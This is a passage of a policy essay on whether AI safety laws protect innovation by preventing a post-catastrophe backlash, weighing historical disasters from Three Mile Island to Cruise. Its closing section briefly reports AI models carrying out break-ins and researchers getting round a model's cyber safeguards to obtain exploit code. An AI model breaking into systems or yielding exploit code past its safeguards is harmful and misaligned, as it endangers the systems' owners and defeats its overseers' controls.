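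The sponsors of the state laws have mostly made weaker claims, which could be true even if a catastrophe caused no backlash. Senator Scott Wiener wrote in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that innovation and safety are "complementary," though he had said in an interview that California should act early to maintain public trust in AI. Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, said the two "don't have to be at odds" in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. His cosponsor, Alex Bores, told Tech Brew in *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025) that he did not want Congress to start work 10 to 20 years late, as it had with social media.

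### How a backlash could slow innovation

After a catastrophe, customers could leave first. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) points out that people adopt a new technology more slowly when they do not trust it. A bank might switch off an AI assistant that worked well, just because its customers had become nervous. If Anthropic lost a tenth of its revenue for one quarter, it would lose about $1.7 billion, or 170 times the generous $10 million estimate of its yearly compliance cost. But customers can come back quickly, and lost sales slow research only if the company spends less on it.

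After a catastrophe, investors would probably ask for a higher return to cover the risk of another accident or a ban. A data center that earns 12% a year is worth building if investors want 10%, but not if they want 15%. Frontier developers are vulnerable to such an increase because they spend huge sums before they earn anything back.

After a catastrophe, insurers could raise their prices or refuse to cover AI, and a hospital that cannot insure a system may not be able to use it. Many American insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, until Congress agreed to share the losses. The federal government has since required insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical attacks. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) calls for the government to require similar estimates for the most severe AI risks. Insurers that already had an estimate might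 be less likely to withdraw in a panic.

Lawsuits could also hurt companies that merely worked with the developer. If a developer could not pay for all the harm it caused, its victims would look for others to sue, such as the cloud company that ran the model or the business that used it. Those companies might then refuse to deal with any developer that could not cover its own losses. The suppliers who abandoned medical implants did much the same. A judgment against one developer could also expose rivals to liability if they had taken the same precautions.

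Laws passed hastily after a catastrophe could do the most lasting harm, because legislators usually take longer to repeal a law than customers take to forget a scare. Curi lists proposals already in circulation, including a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), a pause in advanced development and a compulsory "kill switch." A Democratic aide reminded her that the parties had worked together during the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID pandemic.

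Even some critics of AI regulation dislike how governments act when there is no settled law. After the Trump administration used export controls against an Anthropic model, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer warned that "arbitrary, unexplained" intervention would make companies "slow-walk new models." R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* quotes their post.

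A crackdown after a catastrophe might not achieve much, though. The planners Curi interviewed think Congress could lack the expertise to respond well, and that slowing data center construction could hurt an already fragile economy. Legislators also can't recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded. A hasty law might therefore restrict law-abiding American developers while hardly affecting the most reckless users.

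A safety law could soften this reaction even if it failed to prevent the catastrophe. The Just Security commentary argues that central incident reports would give legislators the information to write targeted rules instead of blanket ones. Amodei describes transparency laws as a way to prepare for "a fast reaction in the future." AI companies are also trying to educate members of Congress about the laws they might pass after a disaster, which could make those laws better drafted or just more favorable to the companies.

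### Why one company's accident harms its rivals

People blame a whole industry when they think the danger comes from the technology rather than one careless company. That could easily happen with AI, since developers build frontier models in similar ways and few customers can judge which is safest.

Suppose five developers share the market equally, and a catastrophe caused by any of them would cost each one $20 billion in lost business. One of them could spend $500 million on a precaution that lowers its own chance of causing the catastrophe by one percentage point. This would reduce its own expected losses by only $200 million, so the precaution would not be worth buying. But it would also reduce its four rivals' combined expected losses by $800 million. If a law made all five take the precaution, each would spend $500 million and avoid about $1 billion in expected losses.

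In practice, the company responsible would lose more than its rivals, so it has a stronger reason to be careful than this example suggests. Customers can also tell AI companies apart to some extent. Within a day of President Trump's attack on Anthropic in February 2026, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. A careful developer might even gain customers after a rival's small accident, but not if the accident led to a ban on every company's models.

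Anthropic's conduct suggests that it is hard for one company to be careful alone. In early 2026 it weakened a promise not to release potentially dangerous models, pledging only not to be the first company to sell them. *Accelerate like hell* reports that Anthropic saw no point in restraining itself unilaterally. The Economist's accompanying editorial, *The squabble between America's government and Anthropic*, suggests that America and China could avoid the same problem by setting global standards, since rules that bound everyone would put neither at a disadvantage.

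Employees of competing developers jointly asked Washington in July to support an international effort on safety, according to Fortune (2026). The sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws later called for an agreement among companies to pace AI development, with independent checks (California State Senate, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*). This suggests the sponsors don't think their own laws solved the problem.

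Unlike a pact, a law binds a company even when it becomes inconvenient. But the state laws do not bind everyone whose accident could hurt the industry. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, or an open-weight model that a criminal had modified, could cause the same backlash.

### Don't companies already want to avoid ruin?

Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in early 2026, so it already had a lot to lose from a catastrophe. This helps explain why the leading developers published safety frameworks before any law required them to. A law that only requires what they would do anyway prevents no additional harm.

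Self-interest gives companies only a limited reason to prevent a catastrophe, however, because bankruptcy caps what they can lose and they do not pay for the damage to their rivals. A developer that expects someone else to cause a catastrophe may also see little benefit in waiting while competitors take its customers.

Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) raises the charge of regulatory capture here too. It mocks the idea that AI needs government involvement to survive and notes that Amodei favors the kind of regulation Anthropic can afford. But his stake in regulation does not make a backlash any less likely.

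### Would the law prevent anything?

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that a law would make a catastrophe less likely. Hendrycks concedes that nobody knows whether stricter rules would have prevented the Three Mile Island accident, and Amodei warns that a law written too early may miss the worst dangers. If a law does not reduce the risk, the industry pays for compliance and may still suffer the backlash after a catastrophe.

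Disclosure could reduce the risk somewhat. A developer that must describe its tests publicly may improve them to avoid embarrassment, and an incident report may help other developers fix the same weakness. But a vague framework like xAI's gives outsiders little to criticize, and no one has measured whether these laws have made an accident less likely.

Stricter laws would probably prevent more harm, but they would also cost more. Supporters of regulation sometimes cite both the low cost of disclosure and the benefits of mandatory testing, but these are features of different laws. In 2024, Anthropic said its goal was a large reduction in risk for "a small and manageable cost." The state laws cost little, but there is no good evidence yet that they have greatly reduced risk.

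### Could fear of a backlash justify any rule?

If a catastrophe is bad enough, almost any restriction might seem worthwhile to prevent it. A legislator could defend a ten-year ban on new models by saying it prevents a disaster that would lead to a twenty-year ban. To avoid this, supporters of a rule need to show how much it lowers the risk and why a less restrictive one would not work nearly as well.

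Opponents have an argument that can be stretched just as far. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *In Support of SB 1047* that he could think of only one sensible reason for technology leaders to oppose the bill so strongly, which was that any concession to people worried about catastrophe might lead to much harsher laws. He points out that the same reasoning would rule out every AI regulation.

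Fear can also lead to bad decisions before any catastrophe happens. The historian Niall Ferguson thinks rational decision-making usually becomes impossible once everyone is talking about an issue. His example in *AIpocalypse Now* (2026) is the sudden enthusiasm for slowing AI down, which Amodei had encouraged. Anthropic warned in 2024 that burdensome or illogical rules could discredit the effort to prevent catastrophes. A bad safety law could therefore cause a backlash against further safety regulation.

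### Who would the public blame?

The public might blame a criminal, a foreign government or the victims' poor security instead of the AI industry. One reader of lc's post imagined a nuclear warhead exploding in a city, with some experts blaming an AI and others suspecting terrorists or human hackers. In this scenario, by the time the evidence points to an AI, reporters have turned to other stories and nobody knows which model was involved.

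The executives Curi describes expect the first catastrophe to be a cyberattack, and blame for a cyberattack is hard to assign. She reports that a hacker from China allegedly used Chinese AI models to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, then asked Claude Code where to sell it. An angry customer could reasonably blame the hacker, the bank, or Chinese or American AI developers. A disaster like the one lc imagined, in which a well-known company's product kills people by itself, would be much more likely to turn the public against AI.

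People may also tolerate more harm than Wooldridge expects. flyingpenguin's *The Hindenburg of AI Crashes Every Day, and Nobody Cares* argues that what he treats as a future disaster is already happening constantly.

The backlash could also come without a catastrophe. Hendrycks notes that in 2010, 67% of American adults who used social media thought its impact was mostly positive, while 64% of Americans later viewed it negatively. That change followed years of privacy scandals, misinformation and worries about mental health rather than a single disaster. Brookings expects AI to follow a similar path, and cites a 2025 survey in which 72% of American adults already had concerns about it. A frontier safety law would do little to prevent a backlash over privacy, bias or lost jobs.

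### Could a disaster speed AI up?

A catastrophe might lead governments to build more powerful AI. If a Chinese model shut down an American power grid, Congress might respond with a larger military AI program. Rob Bensinger, an AI safety researcher, commented that a "warning shot" could plausibly delay advanced AI or bring it closer. Another commenter thought the restrictions on nuclear technology had largely spared military work.

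A cyberattack could also increase commercial demand for AI. According to Curi, most cybersecurity professionals think only AI can defend against AI attacks, so banks and power companies might buy more AI after an attack.

These possibilities weaken the prediction that AI would stall, but they should not much reassure people who value innovation. A government could spend more on AI weapons while restricting the models that doctors and small businesses use. If a race led developers to skip safety tests, a second catastrophe would be more likely.

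### What about the victims?

Some people object to the comparison on moral grounds, because the main reason to prevent a catastrophe is that it would kill or injure people, not that it would be bad for AI companies. If an AI-assisted attack killed 10,000 people and the industry kept growing, the attack would still have been worth preventing at considerable cost.

AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* argues that executives talk about the end of civilization to draw attention away from the harm their products do now. Preventing future deaths does not require ignoring people whom AI is already hurting, but legislators have limited time, and the companies have some influence over how they spend it.

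Supporters of safety laws can reasonably use the backlash argument to persuade someone who cares mainly about innovation, but it is misleading as their only argument. Evidence that industries recover quickly from disasters would then seem to defeat the case for these laws, even though the disasters would still have killed people.

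## Did past disasters hold back the technologies involved?

Some disasters have held a technology back for decades, but several famous examples are weaker evidence of this than they seem. Chernobyl probably slowed nuclear power in much of the world, but American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident. Airplanes were already overtaking airships when the Hindenburg burned, and commercial aviation grew despite decades of fatal crashes.

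People who expect an AI catastrophe to cause a backlash rely heavily on nuclear accidents and the Hindenburg. Those cases support them only if nuclear power and airships would have declined much less without the accidents.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and partly melted. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) reports that official investigators found no injuries and that people nearby received, on average, less radiation than they would normally absorb in two days. The political response was much larger than the physical harm. A presidential commission criticized the nuclear regulator for lax oversight, safety rules became stricter, and from 1980 until 2012 the regulator issued no permits to build new reactors.

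The accident looks like the cause until one counts the orders. The US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* lists every reactor that American utilities and government agencies ordered or cancelled:

| Years | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 to 1978 | 13 | 37 |
| 1979 to 1985 | 0 | 62 |
| 1986 to 2003 | 0 | 9 |

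In the four years before the accident, utilities cancelled nearly three times as many reactors as they ordered. They had already deferred 70 by September 1974, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman, who study energy costs, blame the nuclear industry's troubles mostly on economics. In the 1960s, demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year, fast enough to double in ten years. After the oil crisis of 1973, growth slowed to about 3%, at which doubling takes 24 years. Utilities had planned for the faster growth, so by 1975 they had 35% more capacity than they needed at peak times, instead of the usual 15% to 20%. Interest rates then reached about 20%, which made it very expensive to finance plants that cost a lot to build and earn nothing for years. Koomey adds in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in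 1979 the main cause* that costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident. In *Three Mile Island*, Hultman and Koomey (2013) accept that safety fears turned people against new reactors, but argue that the industry was already in serious trouble.

Poberejsky and Gex think the accident did far more damage. When it happened, 94 American reactors were under construction, and utilities eventually abandoned 42 of them. They cancelled 32 during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three in all the years before the accident. Poberejsky and Gex compare the United States with a weighted mix of other countries and estimate that without the accident the country would have about 200 more reactors today. But their method cannot separate the accident's effect from the effects of other changes that happened mainly in the United States around 1979, such as a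 1978 law that opened the electricity market to independent producers.

They also found that patents for obtaining energy from radioactive sources fell from about 250 a year to about 30 in 1980, and stayed below 50 a year for two decades. But patents mainly about reactors or nuclear power plants belong to other categories, and none of those fell nearly as sharply. Patents for protection against radiation almost tripled.

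The Three Mile Island accident probably led to the cancellation of some half-built reactors and made a recovery in the 1980s less likely. But it happened when the nuclear industry was already declining, so it is poor evidence that one accident can stop a thriving industry. AI developers, whose revenue is growing quickly, are in a much stronger position than American reactor builders were in 1979.

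### Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on April 26, 1986, was far worse. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and a United Nations-backed study later projected up to 4,000 cancer deaths among the people most exposed. The Soviet government waited 36 hours before telling local residents.

Other countries reacted in very different ways. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and the country closed all four of its plants. Finland shelved its plans for a new reactor but started building one in 2005. In Sweden, which had already voted to phase out nuclear power after Three Mile Island, the government resisted intense pressure to speed up the closures. *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents* (Mehic, 2023) found that Swedish areas with more fallout later gave more votes to the Green Party, after adjusting for earlier views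 on nuclear power. This is good evidence that the accident itself changed some people's politics.

Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, studied reactor construction in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. The Chernobyl accident reduced construction worldwide, though in some regions the effect wore off after 10 to 30 years. Three Mile Island had no such worldwide effect. An earlier study by Fuhrmann, which Csereklyei cites, found that both accidents reduced construction, so the result for Three Mile Island is less certain than the one for Chernobyl.

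Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, studied the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. After Chernobyl, annual growth in the number of operating reactors fell by about 0.3 per country. Multiplying 0.301 by 34 countries and 38 years gives 389 missing reactors, more than the 363 that existed in 1985. The researchers also used satellite data to estimate how much a nuclear plant reduces air pollution in the nearest city, mainly by replacing coal. They concluded that each missing plant led to the loss of about 816,000 years of life, or about 318 million in total. They warn readers not to take that total literally, and they could not estimate how many people benefited from a lower risk of meltdowns.

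The timing casts serious doubt on the estimate of 389 reactors. Reactors take about seven and a half years on average to build and bring into commercial service, so most of those due to open in the late 1980s must have been under construction before Chernobyl. Makarin and colleagues estimate that 173 of the lost reactors were American. But American utilities had not ordered a reactor since 1978, and they cancelled only nine from 1986 onward. Poberejsky and Gex blame Three Mile Island for about 200 missing American reactors. The two papers largely attribute the same loss to different accidents, so they can't both be right. The collapse in orders after 1974 suggests that both estimates are too high.

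Oil prices also fell by about half in early 1986, which made fossil fuels more attractive just as nuclear power became less popular. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* calls the accident just one factor in the industry's troubles. It was probably an important one, but nobody has measured well how much it contributed.

The paper by Makarin and colleagues is more convincing about who took advantage of the fear. Relative to other companies, fossil fuel companies gave about 40% more to American politicians in the election cycle that included Chernobyl. After the accident, members of Congress who received more of this money became more likely to vote against nuclear power, especially in close votes. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions began giving many more speeches against it. An accident can therefore do lasting damage to a technology partly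 because it gives competitors an opportunity.

The backlash also made nuclear power less safe in one way. Democracies built few new reactors after 1986 but still needed electricity, so they kept older reactors, which have more accidents, running past their planned retirement dates.

### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami killed about 20,000 people in Japan. The tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. United Nations scientists have found no harm to residents' health from the radiation. Japan's Reconstruction Agency, however, counted 2,313 deaths among evacuees from other effects of the disaster.

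Japan suspended all 54 of its reactors within about a year of the 2011 Fukushima accident, and only 12 were running again by February 2024. Power companies burned more imported fuel, and electricity prices rose. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) found that people used less electricity as a result, which led to more deaths in very cold weather. A Cato Institute brief on the study puts the toll at 1,280 or more between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. The same rate nationwide would mean about 4,600 deaths, so the shutdown probably killed many more people than the radiation did.

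After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed eight reactors almost immediately and decided to close the other nine by 2022. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data from power plants to predict how each would have run without the closures. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They estimated that the phase-out cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution from the coal shortened people's lives.

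Fukushima was only one cause of the German closures. According to an earlier version of the paper by Jarvis and colleagues, a previous government had agreed around 2000 to phase out nuclear power by 2022. Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the newest reactors into the 2030s, then returned to roughly the original date after the accident. The accident therefore changed the outcome of a political decision that was already close. In 2015, 81% of German residents still supported the phase-out.

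Nuclear power has since begun to recover. *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again* (Isachenkov, 2026) describes renewed interest in it. Even the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which closed in 2019, may reopen. Its owner hopes to produce electricity there before the end of 2027, according to *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval* (Acharya, 2026). Still, a recovery that takes 40 years would do little for an AI industry that wants to grow this decade.

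### The Hindenburg

The German airship Hindenburg caught fire while landing in New Jersey on May 6, 1937, and 36 people died. Newsreel cameras filmed the fire. The Zeppelin company finished one more large airship, but the United States refused to sell the company helium, which would have been safer than the hydrogen used in the Hindenburg. Germany scrapped the new airship in 1940, and transatlantic airship passenger service never resumed.

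But airships were losing to a better technology, the flying boat. Pan American Airways began carrying passengers across the Pacific in flying boats in 1936 and across the Atlantic in 1939. A flying boat crossed the Atlantic in about a day, while the Hindenburg took two to three days and needed at least 40 crew for its 50 to 70 passengers. Airships had also been crashing for years. Britain gave up on them after the R101 crash killed 48 people in 1930, and the US Navy lost 73 men on the Akron in 1933. The Hindenburg fire probably ended passenger airships a few years early, and the Second World War would have grounded them anyway.

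The Hindenburg would be a good comparison for AI only if something else could soon do AI's work better, the way airplanes replaced airships. A company whose AI system fails today can switch to a competitor's or go back to employing people, but neither makes AI obsolete.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

The thalidomide case is some of the best historical evidence that a safety law can prevent a disaster. From 1957 onward, doctors in many countries gave the sedative to pregnant women for nausea, and it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), was not satisfied that the drug was safe and refused to approve it. She could refuse because of a 1938 law that Congress passed after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people.

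Congress tightened the law in 1962 anyway. Companies now had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and wait for the FDA's explicit approval. The effectiveness requirement had little to do with thalidomide. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over high prices, and the scandal revived a stalled bill. After an AI catastrophe, Congress might likewise pass whichever bill was ready, whether or not it would have prevented the harm.

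In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the 1962 law's effects. About 42 new drugs a year reached the American market from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He used the size of the drug market in earlier years to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and he attributed nearly all of the fall to the law. After allowing for the ineffective drugs that the law kept out, he concluded that it harmed patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on medicines.

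Critics raised several good objections. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, perhaps because chemists had already made the easier discoveries. Peltzman's main count also treated a slight variation on an old drug the same as a cure. The number of new drugs fell in other countries too. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas estimated in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but only about threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened without the American law, the law roughly halved the productivity of American research. But Britain also tightened its rules after thalidomide, so its decline may partly reflect regulation as well.

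The law also had benefits. When the FDA applied the new standard to older medicines, it found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Patients had been paying for those drugs and sometimes taking them instead of something that worked.

Thalidomide is the clearest case of a disaster leading to a law that substantially slowed innovation. The law required drugs to be approved before sale, so opponents of AI regulation can cite it against licensing but not against disclosure laws. Supporters can cite it as an example of what legislators do after a disaster.

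### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger

Investors lost interest in gene therapy after an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a University of Pennsylvania trial in 1999. He was fairly healthy and controlled his liver disorder with diet and medicine. On September 17, four days after doctors injected him with a modified virus, he died of a severe immune reaction. Federal investigators found that the researchers had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier patients. The trial's leading scientist also had a stake in a company that could have profited from the work. The FDA suspended the university's gene therapy trials.

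Gene therapy progressed slowly after Gelsinger's death in 1999. The European Union did not approve its first gene therapy until 2012, and the United States did not approve one for an inherited disease until 2017. But the early treatments also worked badly. In 1995, a panel for the National Institutes of Health reported that no trial had yet clearly shown a benefit to patients. A French trial successfully treated children without working immune systems, but in 2002 the treatment began to cause leukemia in some of them. Researchers would have needed safer viruses even if Gelsinger had lived.

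The setback may even have led researchers to better methods. Many switched to a different virus that provokes a weaker immune reaction, and the treatment approved in 2017 uses it. Gelsinger's death probably delayed the field by several years, though nobody can say how much of the 18 years between his death and that approval it accounts for.

### Technologies that grew after accidents

Airlines kept growing despite many fatal crashes. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Congress responded by creating a national aviation agency and paying for better air traffic control. Worldwide, airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and 4.5 billion in 2019. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimates that the risk of death fell from one per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

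Strict investigation probably helped aviation grow. Independent investigators publish the causes of each crash, so manufacturers and airlines everywhere can fix the same fault. Aviation shows that an industry can grow under strict safety rules and after a long series of disasters. It does not prove that regulation causes growth, because cheaper tickets and faster planes would have attracted many passengers anyway.

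Individual manufacturers have done worse than the industry. The British de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, broke apart in flight twice in 1954. A redesigned version entered service in 1958, but Boeing was about to take over the market with its 707. Jet travel became popular, mostly on American planes.

Something similar happened to self-driving taxis, which are the closest precedent because they use AI. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. She survived with serious injuries. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise took its cars off the road nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. In December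 2024, General Motors stopped funding the service after spending more than $10 billion on it.

Waymo, Cruise's main American rival, kept its permits and grew from about 10,000 paid rides a week in 2023 to more than 250,000 in April 2025. Regulators and customers evidently distinguished between the two companies. Cruise's conduct helped them do so, because the dispute about the video made the company's honesty an issue as well as self-driving technology. Cruise had also been losing money heavily, so General Motors might have closed it anyway. The accident injured one person, and if a Cruise car had killed a group of schoolchildren, Waymo might have lost its permits too.

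A scare can even encourage innovation. In late 2009, news organizations reported that hospitals had given patients far too much radiation during CT scans, which combine many X-ray images. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, used a difference-in-differences design to compare diagnostic radiation devices with other medical devices. After the scare, companies developed more technologies to reduce the radiation risk and, according to the paper's published version, released more new products overall. They did so even though the FDA took substantially longer to approve diagnostic radiation devices after the scare (Galasso and Luo, 2020, *Online Appendices*).

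Galasso and Luo had found the opposite after lawsuits over medical implants drove suppliers away. The results differed because scanner manufacturers could still get parts, hospitals still needed scanners, and engineers knew how to lower the dose. AI developers might respond to a scare as the scanner manufacturers did if customers could tell a safer model from a more dangerous one. At present customers mostly can't, and nobody yet knows how to remove some of the dangers.

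### The famous cases are not a fair sample

People remember disasters that seem to explain why a technology disappeared, and are less likely to cite those whose industries carried on, even if they killed far more people. The chemical leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, but the world's chemical industry kept growing. The Banqiao dam in China collapsed in 1975, killing at least tens of thousands of people, and China went on to build the largest hydroelectric dam in the world. In 1955, faulty batches of the new polio vaccine paralyzed about 200 Americans and killed 10, but vaccination resumed within weeks.

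A fairer test would list every accident above some level of harm and then check what happened to each technology. No known study has done this across industries. Bhopal and Banqiao suggest that most of the accidents would not have caused lasting setbacks, and that the number of deaths would be a poor predictor of which ones did. People still cite Three Mile Island as the end of the nuclear industry, though as far as anyone can tell it killed nobody.

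Such a list would have its own bias toward technologies already in wide use, since only those can kill thousands of people. It might omit a technology that investors abandoned after a small early accident.

### What makes a setback last?

The availability of substitutes probably matters most. Electricity from coal works just as well as electricity from uranium, so a country could give up reactors and still have power. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023) found that nuclear growth in democracies slowed more where fossil fuel reserves were large. People had no good alternative to flying when they needed to cross an ocean quickly, or to vaccination when they needed to protect a child from polio, so they soon returned to both.

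AI as a whole has no close substitute for many tasks, which should help it survive a catastrophe. But last year's model is a very good substitute for a frontier model, so a public that would never give up AI might happily support a ban on anything more powerful than it already has. Supersonic planes also had a good substitute. A Concorde crashed in 2000, killing 113 people, and airlines retired the plane three years later, partly because it was expensive to run. Almost nobody lost the ability to travel, because ordinary jets were still available. A backlash that stopped progress only at the frontier would still prevent a great deal of innovation.

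People are more forgiving of a technology's accidents when they can see its benefits. Airline passengers know what they get in return for the risk, whereas households cannot tell whether their electricity came from a reactor. People who use AI every day are like the passengers, but those who fear losing their jobs to it may see only the danger.

People judge a risk by how frightening it is as well as by how many people it kills. The psychologist Paul Slovic, whose work Csereklyei summarizes, found that the public dreads nuclear power and regards its risks as unknown. People see the danger as uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and likely to affect future generations. An AI-assisted biological attack would have all of those features. A cyberattack that closed banks for a week would cause great anger but probably less dread.

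A technology with few suppliers is fragile. One German company built the big passenger airships, so its failure ended the industry. Self-driving taxis survived the loss of Cruise because Waymo could keep operating. Frontier AI has several developers, but one government order could stop all the American ones.

Trust in the people responsible affects whether the public accepts a promise to do better. The Carnegie Endowment argues that nuclear accidents, beginning with Chernobyl, became associated with corruption and secrecy, and that new plants need lasting public confidence. Cruise lost its permits partly because of what it told regulators. Aviation has a reputation for honesty and openness because investigators explain each crash in public. The incident reports that state AI laws require could help build trust. But a developer that reported a danger vaguely or late would look worse after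 a catastrophe than one that had never promised to report it.

How much a disaster holds back a technology also depends on how quickly companies can invest in it. A reactor takes years to build and decades to pay for itself, so a utility needs confidence that the rules will last. AI developers could restart quickly after a short pause, but building their data centers takes longer and costs much more.

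These conditions are plausible but untested explanations. With so few well-studied disasters and at least six possible causes, almost any pattern could be a coincidence. AI could inspire dread and has huge upfront costs, like nuclear power, but it is also useful and lacks a substitute, like aviation. Based on this record, a permanent retreat from AI is unlikely, but a delay of several years in developing the most advanced systems is quite possible.

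| Disaster | Direct harm | Close substitute | What happened to the technology | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No known injuries | Coal | No new American reactor orders for decades | Orders had collapsed after 1974 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 early deaths; up to 4,000 projected | Coal and gas | Less construction worldwide, for 10 to 30 years in some regions | Cheaper fossil fuels and earlier falls in orders |
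| Fukushima, 2011 | No known harm to residents from radiation; over 2,000 deaths among evacuees | Coal and gas | Long shutdown in Japan; faster phase-out in Germany | Germany had agreed to a phase-out around 2000 |
| Hindenburg, 1937 | 36 deaths | Airplanes | Passenger airships disappeared | Airplanes were already overtaking them |
| Thalidomide, 1957 to 1961 | About 10,000 babies with birth defects | Older drugs, for some illnesses | Fewer new American drugs after the 1962 law | Numbers were falling earlier, and also abroad |
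| Gelsinger's death, 1999 | 1 death | Few for many inherited diseases | Probably several years' delay | Early treatments worked badly |
| Airline crashes | Many thousands of deaths over decades | None for fast long-distance travel | Rapid growth and much greater safety | Cheaper and faster flights drove the growth |
| Cruise, 2023 | 1 serious injury | Waymo and human drivers | Cruise closed; Waymo expanded | Cruise was already losing money |
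| CT overdoses, 2009 | Patients received excess radiation | Other scans, for some patients | More safety technology and more new products | Pressure from regulators may explain part of it |

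## How have governments, customers and investors reacted to AI incidents so far?

Customers and investors mostly carried on as usual after the AI incidents of 2026, while politicians opened inquiries and proposed laws that Congress has not passed. The harshest government action came in June, when the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, although neither was known to have harmed anyone. These reactions are only weak evidence that a catastrophe would not cause a backlash, because none of the incidents was close to catastrophic.

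| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | The government learns of a way around Fable 5's safeguards | Export controls; Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until July 1 |
| July 16 to 21 | Hugging Face reports a break-in, and OpenAI says its models did it | A report to law enforcement; rival executives demand details; OpenAI slows a release |
| July 30 to September 9 | Anthropic discloses four break-ins by its models; Meta and Google confirm others | No known government order |
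| September 8 to 10 | An Anthropic researcher resigns over safety | A Senate investigation; a bill to pause advanced AI |
| November 3 | Local votes on data centers | Voters side against the industry almost everywhere |
| November 30 | No particular incident | Anthropic delays its next training run |

### Why Anthropic withdrew Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

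On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign citizen access to either model. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use them. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone, as it explained that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

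The two sides disagree about how dangerous the flaw was and how Anthropic responded, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the flaw enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials had wanted Fable withdrawn within 90 minutes and had given no details, and that the company never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

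Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested, including a Chinese one and some of its own weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. If so, withdrawing Fable did little for security, because an attacker could use another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that about 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had already written to the government that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good."

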